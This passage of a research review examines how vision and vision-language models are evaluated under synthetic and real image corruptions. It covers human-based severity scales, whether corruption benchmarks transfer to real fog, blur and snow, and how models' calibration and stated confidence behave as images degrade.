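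Using the clean-image label does less harm when the model must pick an answer and the evaluator scores its confidence. If four plate numbers fit the blocks equally well, a calibrated model picks one with confidence 0.25. Over many such images it is right a quarter of the time, so its calibration error is zero. The label is in effect a random draw from the plausible answers. It can be used to score probabilities fairly over many images, but not to judge whether a particular guess was reasonable.

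This defence fails when the corruption changes the answer. Flipping a picture from left to right may change which person stands on the left, and inverting the colours turns a red car cyan. A model that confidently and correctly describes the altered picture would be marked wrong, and lowering its confidence would make the description worse. Among the MMBench categories, questions about image style lost the most accuracy on average, 5.3 points. Some of that loss may be a labelling problem. A photograph reduced to a few flat colours can look like a print, so "photograph" may no longer be the only reasonable answer.

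An evaluator could handle both problems by recording, for each combination of image, corruption and question, whether the original answer still holds, a different answer is now correct, or the image no longer determines the answer. The obvious way to do this is to show people the corrupted images.

### Using people's answers as the scale

Researchers have collected such answers for years, mostly to compare human and machine accuracy. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses a dataset that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. It contains about 83,000 human trials on 12 kinds of graded distortion, in which participants sorted each picture into one of 16 categories.

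*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) turns answers from the same benchmark into a table for each distortion level, showing how often people gave each answer for each true category. A row might show that people called cats "cat" 60 per cent of the time and "dog" 25 per cent, which would measure human doubt in a way that a level number doesn't. But each row pools many pictures, so an even split between "cat" and "dog" could mean that every picture was doubtful, or that half were clearly cats and the rest looked clearly like dogs. To find the right confidence for one picture, an evaluator needs several people's answers to that picture.

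Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, came closer to a human scale. They object that the same brightening setting makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore place each damaged image on a scale of visual change,

$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\text{VIF})$$

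where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The scale runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for a complete loss. They chose corruption settings at random instead of using five fixed ones, and found that ImageNet-C left much of the range uncovered.

They then collected about 70,000 answers to corrupted pictures and 50,000 to clean ones from 7,718 people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Plotting accuracy against visual change gives one curve for people and another for each model. Their main index is

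$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^{h}}$$

Here *A<sup>h</sup>* is the area under the human curve, and *A<sup>hm</sup>* is the area by which people lead the model where they lead. If people average 60 per cent over the whole range and their lead averages 12 points, the index is 0.8. No model matched people over the full range. People coped about equally well with different kinds of noise, while the networks did not, so corruptions that are similarly hard for people can differ in difficulty for a model.

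VIF takes no account of the question, so Δ<sub>v</sub> has the same limitation as PSNR or LPIPS. The human curve supplies what is missing. An evaluator could drop Δ<sub>v</sub> and define severity directly by how far people's accuracy has fallen towards chance:

$$s=\frac{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{damaged}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose people name 97 per cent of clean dishes correctly from four options, so chance is 25 per cent. If they name 79 per cent of the pixelated copies correctly, *s* is 0.25. The evaluator would then look for the noise strength that also lowers people's accuracy to 79 per cent, and compare models on those two sets. The evaluator would have to collect new answers for a new question.

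Collecting the answers would take considerable but not prohibitive work. Ferdous's food test used 1,800 damaged pictures, so fifty answers to each would come to 90,000, fewer than Shen and colleagues collected in total. Each participant should see only one version of any photograph, as in Shen and colleagues' study, because someone who has seen the clean picture of ravioli will recognize it in the damaged one. Participants should also have a "can't tell" option. They must answer the same question as the model, because someone can tell that a picture is blurred without being able to tell what food it shows. In *DistortBench* (2026), three annotators named the damage instead, and their majority vote was right on all seven Gaussian-blur images that reached a consensus.

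People are an imperfect standard, however, because they don't pick up all the information in an image. Li and colleagues tested 19 people on LAION-C over 11,400 trials, giving them 2.5 seconds to view each picture. They had set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard network would fall to chance. The best person beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion, but the best model was far more accurate than the best person on pictures covered with stickers or geometric shapes. Shen and colleagues got a different result, and their study also used different corruptions, models and viewing times. The two studies also differ in whether they compare models with average people or the best person.

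For the sticker images, "can't tell" may be a reasonable answer from a person but an unnecessary refusal from a model. An evaluator can check by training a network on the same damage. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy on the sticker images rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent, so many pictures that the network had got wrong still contained enough evidence for the right answer. The remaining 32.6 per cent is a rough upper limit on how often the stickers would force a model to be wrong, since a better network might get more of the images right. Human answers alone can't provide that limit.

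## Do results carry over to real degraded photographs?

A severity scale based on people's answers would still describe only artificial damage. Developers also need to know whether a model that handles synthetic blur well will do the same with a photograph taken from a moving bus. Published findings conflict, partly because researchers have defined real-world tests differently, and partly because only some of them accounted for how good models tend to do better on all tests.

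### The dispute of 2020

The disagreement goes back to two studies of ImageNet classifiers. The networks they tested are now old, but how the two teams measured robustness still matters for interpreting newer results.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, and they explain why with two models. One gets 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 per cent on a shifted one, and the other gets 90 and 76. The second model wins on the shifted test but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses only 5. Their solution is effective robustness, the accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy would predict:

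$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the standard test, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted test, and *β* predicts an ordinary model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. They estimated *β* by fitting a line to 78 models with no special robustness training, on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the standard test usually score 68 on the shifted one, and those that score 90 usually score 79. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 7 points, and the second has −3.

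A method can raise effective robustness without being useful, because it can also lower accuracy on both the original and shifted tests. On one test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the shifted test averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the models without this training.

Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on image corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2's newer photographs. Among models with robustness training or extra training data, the correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted behaviour on new datasets better than others. But models trained on brightness or Gaussian blur had little effective robustness on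 those datasets, which suggests that the better predictions did not reflect robustness that training on these corruptions could transfer.

However, effective robustness barely varies on ImageNet-V2, which makes a correlation with it hard to find. Standard accuracy accounts for almost all the differences between ordinary models there. Even the best model, which had hundreds of millions of extra training images, only narrowed the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

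The natural shifts were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames. Some of the frames may well contain motion blur, but nobody selected any of these images for being blurred, dark or foggy. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that coping with corruptions is not a general ability to cope with new data, but much weaker evidence about how models perform on blurry photographs.

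Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested networks on real blurry photographs. They searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 categories. They then compared four approaches meant to make a network more robust: making it larger, pretraining it on more data, training it with varied augmentations, and adding self-attention, which helps it relate distant parts of an image. The table simplifies their findings, with "yes" where an approach helped.

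| Approach | ImageNet-C | Real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | DeepFashion Remixed (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Self-attention | yes | yes | no | no |
| Varied augmentation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| More pretraining | yes | yes | no | no |

Every approach that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the photographs cover only blur, one of ImageNet-C's four corruption families. The columns also record only whether an approach helped, so one that cut errors by ten points on synthetic blur and by one point on real blur would get a "yes" in both.

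Their results on changes other than blur are closer to those of Taori and colleagues. The clothing pictures varied in viewpoint, zoom, size and how much of the garment was hidden, and none of the four approaches made a substantial difference. A network trained to classify shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada had an error of 27.2 per cent on new pictures from those countries, 28.6 per cent on pictures from an older camera, and 56.7 per cent on pictures from France. With four kinds of augmentation, the error in France was between 55.4 and 59.3 per cent.

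Most of the conflict disappears when each type of shift is considered separately. Robustness to synthetic blur probably helps with real blur, but does little for a model tested on French shopfronts when it was trained without them. The two teams agree about ImageNet-R, where Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix.

### Real weather on the road

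The more recent *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in ordinary weather. The paper tests each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and on ACDC, a dataset of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

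Their main score is mean intersection over union. For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to that class by the number that either assigned to it, then average the results over the classes. They used only severity level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

The Cityscapes list has 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). The intervals in the table come from a standard formula that treats these as 26 independent models.

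| Synthetic test | Real images | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the models are closely related. Six of the 26, for example, are different sizes of the same design.

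Agnihotri and colleagues take the first row to mean that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images", but the other rows make this hard to accept. Performance on synthetic snow is a good predictor of performance in real snow, although the two look quite different to a person. Synthetic fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog, and the frost corruption, which lays a picture of frost over the image, is a better one. If the corruptions worked by reproducing the physical effect, synthetic fog should be the best predictor for real fog. Its poor showing fits the objection that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, though with so few models the gap between fog and frost could partly be chance.

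The comparison with night is limited because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker. The correlation of 0.270 is therefore weak evidence of how well a realistic darkening program would do.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy. It covers 76 trained segmentation models over four datasets, along with 61 object detectors. But it shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the same University of Mannheim research group produced the 2025 weather study with the same benchmarking tool.

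### How a high correlation can mislead

The correlations from the driving study compare raw scores. A model that is better at segmenting streets tends to score higher on clean images, in synthetic snow and in real snow, and this alone can produce a high correlation between the synthetic and real snow scores. The invented example below shows how strong this effect can be. In it, ordinary models lose 20 percentage points under synthetic damage and 10 on real bad photographs, and a model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual score and the score expected from those losses.

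| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, synthetic damage (%) | Accuracy, real bad photographs (%) | Effective robustness, synthetic | Effective robustness, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 34 | 38 | +4 | −2 |
| B | 60 | 38 | 54 | −2 | +4 |
| C | 70 | 46 | 60 | −4 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 58 | 66 | −2 | −4 |
| E | 90 | 74 | 82 | +4 | +2 |

Raw accuracies on synthetic and real damage correlate at 0.95, but the two columns of effective robustness have a correlation of exactly zero. A and E resist synthetic damage equally well for their level of accuracy, yet one does worse than expected on real photographs and the other does better.

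In this example, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on real bad photographs better than the corruption test does, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.95. A developer who only wants to choose among the five models could therefore skip the corruptions. Despite the 0.95 correlation, there is no reason to expect that paying for training that improves the synthetic score would bring any benefit on real photographs.

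It is uncertain whether the driving results are like this. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that models with transformer backbones, which rely heavily on self-attention, hold up better under corruption than convolutional ones, though their clean scores are only slightly higher. If the transformer models also do better in real snow than their clean scores predict, some of the 0.867 correlation reflects robustness that carries over. The raw correlations fit that explanation and the general-quality one equally well.

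The driving team could probably distinguish the two with data it already has. It would fit one line predicting synthetic scores from clean scores and another predicting real-weather scores from clean scores, then correlate the residuals. The same check would help with ImageNet-Syn2Nat, which correlated losses in accuracy, because those losses can still depend on a network's initial accuracy.

### Confidence is a separate question

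Every comparison so far concerns accuracy or a segmentation score. None of them shows whether a model's confidence on synthetic corruptions predicts its confidence on real degraded photographs, and accuracy could transfer well even if confidence did not. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time in both synthetic and real snow, but its average confidence is 0.72 in synthetic snow and 0.90 in real snow. Its accuracy would transfer perfectly, but a deferral threshold set on the synthetic images would let through far too many errors on the real ones. This could happen if real snow made a road look like another surface that was common in the training data, so that the model misclassified the road with high confidence.

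The broadest evidence about confidence under natural shifts comes from Roschewitz and colleagues. They tested energy-based calibration, which had done best in comparisons on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. This method gives each image its own temperature, based on a summary of the network's raw scores, and also calibrates on unrelated texture photographs. When they gave ordinary temperature scaling the same photographs, it did at least as well under natural shifts. Once every method had the extra photographs, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

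The energy-based method was still among the best under natural shifts, so that result isn't a failure of transfer. Its earlier lead on corruptions may also have come from the extra images, in which case the synthetic tests identified a useful approach but were misleading about which part of it helped.

Density-aware calibration gives clearer evidence that gains on synthetic corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts. It adjusts confidence according to how far an image lies from familiar ones in the network's internal features, and combining it with the energy-based method had produced the best results on corrupted images. Under natural shifts, it substantially improved calibration on mammograms from a different scanner, worsened it for some methods on tissue slides with different staining, and did little on many of the other datasets. A developer who chose it for its ImageNet-C results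 could have ended up with less reliable confidence estimates than before.

Training choices also affected calibration under shift. When no adjustment was made after training, networks trained with two combined penalties on overconfidence had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those tasks, both with new subtypes of familiar categories, the combination halved the error compared with ordinary training. So developers can reduce overconfidence under natural shift without knowing the shift in advance.

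But these shifts are changes of scanner, staining, place, population and image type. A change of scanner is the closest of these to image damage, because it may alter noise and contrast. None of the eight tasks tests models on photographs that are out of focus, badly lit or foggy.

### Fog measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, come closer to the original question because they record VLMs' confidence in fog of known thickness. The fog is simulated, although its severity scale, in metres of visibility, sounds like a measurement of real weather. They took 1,000 ordinary photographs from COCO, estimated the distance to each point with a depth model, and applied the same optical formula that 3D Common Corruptions uses. They also simulated their underwater images, using dry-land photographs and the light absorption of pure water.

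Visibility has an exact meaning here. It is the distance *V* at which a black object keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast against the fog. Setting the transmission in the fog formula to 0.02 gives

$$V=\frac{\ln 50}{\beta}\approx\frac{3.912}{\beta}$$

where *β* is again the thickness of the fog. They used eight levels from 250 metres down to 1.95, halving the visibility each time. A red box, drawn after the fog so that it stayed visible, marked one object in each picture, and the model had to choose its name from four options. They tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters, two of them on only part of the set. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B show the general pattern.

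| Visibility | Accuracy | Average answer probability | Average verbalized confidence | Share choosing "I cannot tell" when offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

At 1.95 metres the model is guessing, but its average answer probability is still 0.81. The average is 0.82 on a plain grey image, so at that distance the probability reflects the question and the options, not the picture. Three of the other models behaved similarly. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but it was underconfident even on clear pictures.

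The answer probabilities remain useful in moderate fog. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B's error-detection AUROC is 0.89, so its wrong answers usually have lower confidence than its right ones, even though its average confidence is too high. At 1.95 metres the AUROC falls to 0.53, close to chance. A confidence threshold chosen in clear weather would be risky, because at visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and water combined, only 45 per cent of this model's answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were right.

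Fauzan and Surya summarize the lag between accuracy and confidence as

$$W=\log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}$$

The comparison uses the visibilities at which accuracy and answer probability have fallen halfway from their clean values to chance. For the four overconfident models in fog, the reported ratio of these visibilities is at least 6.2, with answer probability falling in thicker fog than accuracy. This number depends mainly on the thickest fog tested. The halfway point for Qwen3-VL-2B's answer probability would be about 0.63, but it is still 0.82 on a blank image, so more fog is unlikely to bring it down that far. Testing thicker fog would therefore have produced a larger ratio without any change in the model.

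Giving the models an explicit option not to answer helped on the naming task. When the option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four overconfident models chose it for 85 to 97 per cent of questions at 7.8 metres. SmolVLM2 chose it for 96 per cent of questions even without fog. When the option was simply "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for only 53 per cent of questions at 7.8 metres. On yes-or-no questions about the same objects, the overconfident models almost never chose either option, and in the thickest fog they answered "no" to nearly everything.

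Fauzan and Surya also converted ImageNet-C's fog levels into metres by finding the physical fog that leaves the same contrast. Levels 1 to 5 correspond to median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. At those distances, all five models stayed within about 5 points of their clean accuracy. Accuracy fell halfway to chance only when visibility dropped to 12 to 16 metres. A test with ImageNet-C's fog would therefore have found almost no failures and revealed almost nothing about the models' confidence in wrong answers.

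The conversion is rough, because a single level covers a wide range of visibilities from one picture to the next, and the contrast measure chosen in advance gave results that made no sense. Visibility of 55 metres is also not mild by ordinary standards, since meteorologists call it fog once visibility drops below a kilometre. The failure point is low partly because the objects in these photographs are near, with a typical scene depth of about 14 metres. The formula depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so if the same objects were four times as far away and looked just as large, accuracy would fall halfway at about 48 to 64 metres, which overlaps with ImageNet-C's range. A fog level that is harmless for snapshots may therefore be a serious test for a car, which has to detect objects farther away.

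This fog is more realistic than ImageNet-C's, but it is still a simulation and can't show that the same lag occurs in real fog. The scale of the depth estimates is unverified, the fog is equally thick everywhere, and the formula leaves out the blur that scattered light adds. The photographers could also see their subjects, and few of these pictures would have been taken in real fog with 8 metres' visibility.

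### What a direct test would need

Fauzan and Surya point out that driving datasets with real fog and matching clear scenes already exist. An evaluator could use them to ask VLMs the same questions about real and simulated fog, and record the models' accuracy and confidence. The evaluator should match the two sets on accuracy, because otherwise a difference in confidence might only mean that the real fog was thicker.

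Suppose a model answers 99 per cent of questions correctly in clear scenes and 70 per cent in real fog. The evaluator adds synthetic fog to the clear scenes until accuracy there is also 70 per cent, then applies one confidence threshold, fixed on other clear images, to both foggy sets. With 1,000 questions in each set, accuracy would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Suppose also that 12 per cent of all answers in synthetic fog were wrong but above the threshold. If the figure in real fog were also about 12 per cent, the synthetic test would have estimated the risk accurately. If the real figure were 25 per cent, a threshold that looked acceptable in the test would let through about twice as many errors in real fog, even though accuracy was the same in both sets.

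## Does a model's confidence fall as the image gets worse?

Comparing real and synthetic fog is only useful for a model whose confidence responds to image damage. In the VLM studies so far, stated confidence usually falls a little as images get worse, but much less than accuracy does. Answer probability is more useful under moderate damage, but it can stay high even when the damage is so severe that the model is guessing.

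### Three commercial models and 78 questions

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial VLMs from 2023 and 2024. The models answered 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting tasks. The team applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression to the images at five levels each. For the easy and tricky questions, they also asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent with each answer. Including the undamaged originals, there were 3,744 queries across the three models. The question sets were small because the questions were open-ended and the team had to mark the replies by hand.

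Most stated confidences were between 80 and 100 per cent, whatever the severity. On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as severity increased, but confidence hardly changed. Average confidence on these questions was higher than accuracy for every model, corruption and severity level. On the tricky questions, accuracy fell further and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened.

Borszukovszki and colleagues fitted a straight line to ECE against severity for each model and corruption. The table gives each line's R², the share of the variation in ECE that it accounts for.

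| Corruption | Easy: Claude | Easy: Gemini | Easy: GPT-4V | Tricky: Claude | Tricky: Gemini | Tricky: GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Defocus blur | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| JPEG compression | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

All 18 lines slope upwards. If each line is fitted to six points (the originals and five levels), it needs an R² of about 0.66 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. All nine lines for the tricky questions pass, but only two of the nine for the easy questions do. The weak trends on easy questions aren't necessarily a problem, because Ovadia and colleagues' condition about falling accuracy implies that a model needn't become much less confident while it can still answer.

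With only 29 questions, each ECE value is also rough, because a single answer changes accuracy by more than 3 points. A perfectly calibrated model with all its answers in one bin would still have an average ECE of about 0.04 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.07 at 50 per cent, by chance. This difference could account for a small part of the rise in ECE as accuracy falls.

One of the published examples shows why a modest decline in confidence may not help with deferral. Claude had to say where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. On the clean picture, it named the bridge with 90 per cent confidence. As the blur grew, it answered "Kyoto, Japan" at 80, 75 and 70 per cent, then Lake Como in Italy at 75, and finally "Lake" at 60. Its confidence fell by 30 points, but a threshold of 72 per cent would have deferred one of the correct answers and accepted Lake Como.

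The models did worse on the counting tasks. They had to give a range that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true number, but the ranges usually contained it less than 25 per cent of the time. This was true even for the clean photographs, and damaging the images more made no consistent difference. Some of the single-number guesses were quite close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow.

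Borszukovszki and colleagues left out motion blur and zoom blur because these might change what a picture means. For example, the easy set includes the question "Is the horse running down the street?", and motion blur could make a standing horse appear to be running. Leaving these blurs out kept the marking fair, but it also means the test was designed to avoid ambiguity. Some ambiguity remained, because the models sometimes mistook noisy photographs for pointillist paintings, which are made of small coloured dots.

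### Refusing to answer

A model can decline to answer instead of stating a low confidence. Borszukovszki and colleagues considered this good behaviour when a picture was unreadable, so they did not mark refusals wrong. They could not mark them right either, so they excluded them when calculating accuracy and confidence. GPT-4V refused far more often than the other two models on blurred pictures in the easy set and on the tricky questions, and it had the lowest ECE on both sets. The researchers concluded that refusing can improve a model's calibration.

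Suppose three models are each given 30 damaged images, 20 of them still readable, and every answer they produce comes with a confidence of 0.9.

| Model | What it does | Answers | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers everything | 30 | 19 | 0.27 |
| B | Refuses the 10 unreadable pictures | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| C | Also refuses 10 readable pictures | 10 | 9 | 0 |

B is much safer to use than A, although its stated confidence is just as uninformative. Its uncertainty shows only in its refusals. C is far less useful than B but has the same perfect ECE, so, as with the licence plates, the evaluator also needs to know how many questions each model answered and how many of the refused pictures were readable.

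A model may refuse for reasons other than doubt about the answer. Gemini declined eight times because an image conflicted with its safety settings. None of the photographs was explicit, so it had probably mistaken heavy distortion for explicit content. Some responses are also hard to classify as refusals or answers. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly identified an ear tag in the clean picture. Under the heaviest noise, it said it couldn't make out the details but still gave a confidence of 30 per cent.

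The paper is inconsistent about which corruptions the models detect. According to its discussion of results, they are more likely to detect blur than noise, but according to a later passage on ethics, GPT-4V detects noise but not other corruptions. GPT-4V's frequent refusals on blurred pictures fit the first account better.

A model may also refuse when its stated confidence doesn't indicate a problem, as Qwen3-VL-2B did in the thickest fog of Fauzan and Surya's test. An evaluator who records only stated confidence would miss the refusal.

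### A constant that looks calibrated

A rising ECE is weaker evidence about confidence than it may seem. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 of 100 clean images right has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, like the earlier model whose confidence was always 0.71.

If corruption lowers accuracy to 70 per cent and then to 40, ECE rises to 0.2 and then to 0.5, but only because accuracy falls. The AUROC stays at 0.5, so the model's confidence estimates are as uninformative on the clean images as on the corrupted ones.

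Ferdous found that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions of the food test. In low light, its calibration error closely followed what a fixed confidence of 0.9 would produce.

| | Clean | Low light, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.039 | 0.650 |
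| ECE of a constant 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Calibration looks better at level 2 than on clean images because accuracy has fallen towards the stated confidence, as it did for Hekler and colleagues' underconfident classifiers. At level 3, accuracy is down by 77 points, while stated confidence is down by about 3.

Temperature scaling can't fix this. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 to the stated confidences on clean images, which squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes about 0.99 (81 to 1). The rescaled confidences match accuracy on clean images almost perfectly, with ECE falling from 0.090 to 0.002. But in severe low light, where the model was right only 22 per cent of the time, ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

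Confidence may have stayed nearly constant partly because the model imitated a sample reply in the prompt, which included "Confidence: 85". Ferdous acknowledges this possibility. Two other templates without a sample reply produced no usable confidence scores on the five pilot questions, so the study can't separate the prompt's influence from the model's own tendency.

### Stated confidence and answer probability

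Evaluators can also read the answer probability from open models, which Borszukovszki and colleagues couldn't do with their commercial ones. Ferdous compared it with stated confidence on the same answers. For Qwen2-VL-2B, Ferdous highlights four conditions in which the confidence intervals for the two measures' AUROCs don't overlap, but accuracy in all four is 0.99, so each AUROC depends on a single wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling the 100 answers, and every resample contains either that same error or no error, so they can't show how much the result would change with a different mistake.

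The better evidence comes from conditions with more errors. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals.

| Condition | Wrong answers in 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, level 3 | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Shrinking and enlarging, level 3 | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Low light, level 2 | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
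| Glare, level 3 | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| Low light, level 3 | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

Under moderate damage, the answer probability was much better than stated confidence at picking out this model's mistakes. The intervals don't overlap in the first three rows. Each AUROC here rests on seven or eight errors, which is still few, but the results are consistent across conditions.

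In severe low light, the model's accuracy is 0.22, about what guessing among four options would give. If it is guessing, nothing it computes could separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so an AUROC near 0.5 is the best it can do. But its confidence stays far too high. Answer probability fell by only about 0.06 from clean images to severe low light, leaving an ECE of 0.606. Ferdous recommends AUROC as the more informative measure for small VLMs, which is right for conditions where the model is mostly correct, but in severe low light ECE is the measure that shows the overconfidence.

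SmolVLM, the second model, got 42 per cent of the dark pictures right, with an interval of 32 to 52 per cent that excludes chance. The pictures therefore still held some evidence about the answer. Qwen2-VL-2B failed to use it, so at least some of that model's uncertainty was epistemic.

SmolVLM's answer probability was less useful. Under the strongest glare, its AUROC was 0.67, and its answer probability averaged 0.905 even though it made 26 errors and its accuracy was 0.74. In severe low light, the average was still 0.838. Its stated confidence couldn't be tested because it gave a usable number in only one of 15 pilot attempts. The evidence that answer probability works better than stated confidence therefore comes from one model and one set of 100 food photographs.

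The format forced both models to choose an option, so Ferdous's results don't show whether either would have declined to name a dish in a dark image if the prompt had allowed it.

### Predicting the loss in advance

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether 27 open and 6 proprietary models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, could predict their own accuracy on damaged images. They showed each model three example questions with images at one level of damage and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They averaged nine replies, from three sets of examples and three wordings, and compared the predicted loss of accuracy with the loss measured on separate questions.

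The questions covered text recognition, small details in large images, attributes such as colour, and values in charts. Kim and Moon used a pilot with three models to choose five levels for blur, noise, JPEG compression and occlusion, so that accuracy would fall in roughly even steps towards chance. This gives their levels a clearer meaning than most severity scales, at least for those models. They also reduced the resolution in steps and, as a separate test, used undamaged photographs with increasing numbers of objects to count.

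| Condition | Open models analyzed | Predicted a fall of at least 10 points | Prediction changed by no more than 5 points | Predicted a larger fall than they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 0 | 23 |
| Occlusion | 25 | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 1 | 13 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 3 | 17 |
| More objects to count | 27 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

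Nearly all the models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and most predicted a larger drop than occurred. Predicted accuracy often fell to zero, while actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to chance. A model may be predicting how often it could identify the answer from the image, without allowing for lucky guesses.

The two studies asked for different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-constant confidence in Ferdous's test. A model may detect that a set of pictures is badly blurred and still give each answer its usual confidence of 0.9. Asking one model both questions would help, but Kim and Moon had to leave Qwen2-VL-2B out of the analysis of blur, noise, compression and occlusion because too few of its replies followed the required format.

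A model can expect a loss without accurately predicting its size. Kim and Moon compared each model's prediction with a simple baseline, the average loss of the other open models. The baseline was more accurate for nearly every open model in every condition. Across the four kinds of damage other than lower resolution, the open models' predictions were on average 15 points further from their actual losses than the baseline was. For GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gaps were only 2 and 3 points. On lower resolution, those two models matched the baseline, but only because it was a poor estimate of their losses. Their own predictions were still off by about 13 and 11 points.

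The last row of the table matters most for the wider dispute because it tests a difficulty that leaves the picture sharp. Counting 40 objects is much harder than counting two, but most models predicted nearly the same accuracy for both, and every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would fall. The models' predictions responded to visible damage but not to this kind of difficulty. The overly narrow ranges in the earlier counting tasks also suggest this, although they came from older models and a different prompt.

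All these models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest level where the software allowed it. Kim and Moon reran two open models with reasoning on. For lower resolution and object counts together, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 32.3 to 9.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 36.9 to 29.3 for Gemma-4-31B. Models that reason before replying may do considerably better than the main results suggest, though two models are too few to tell how often.

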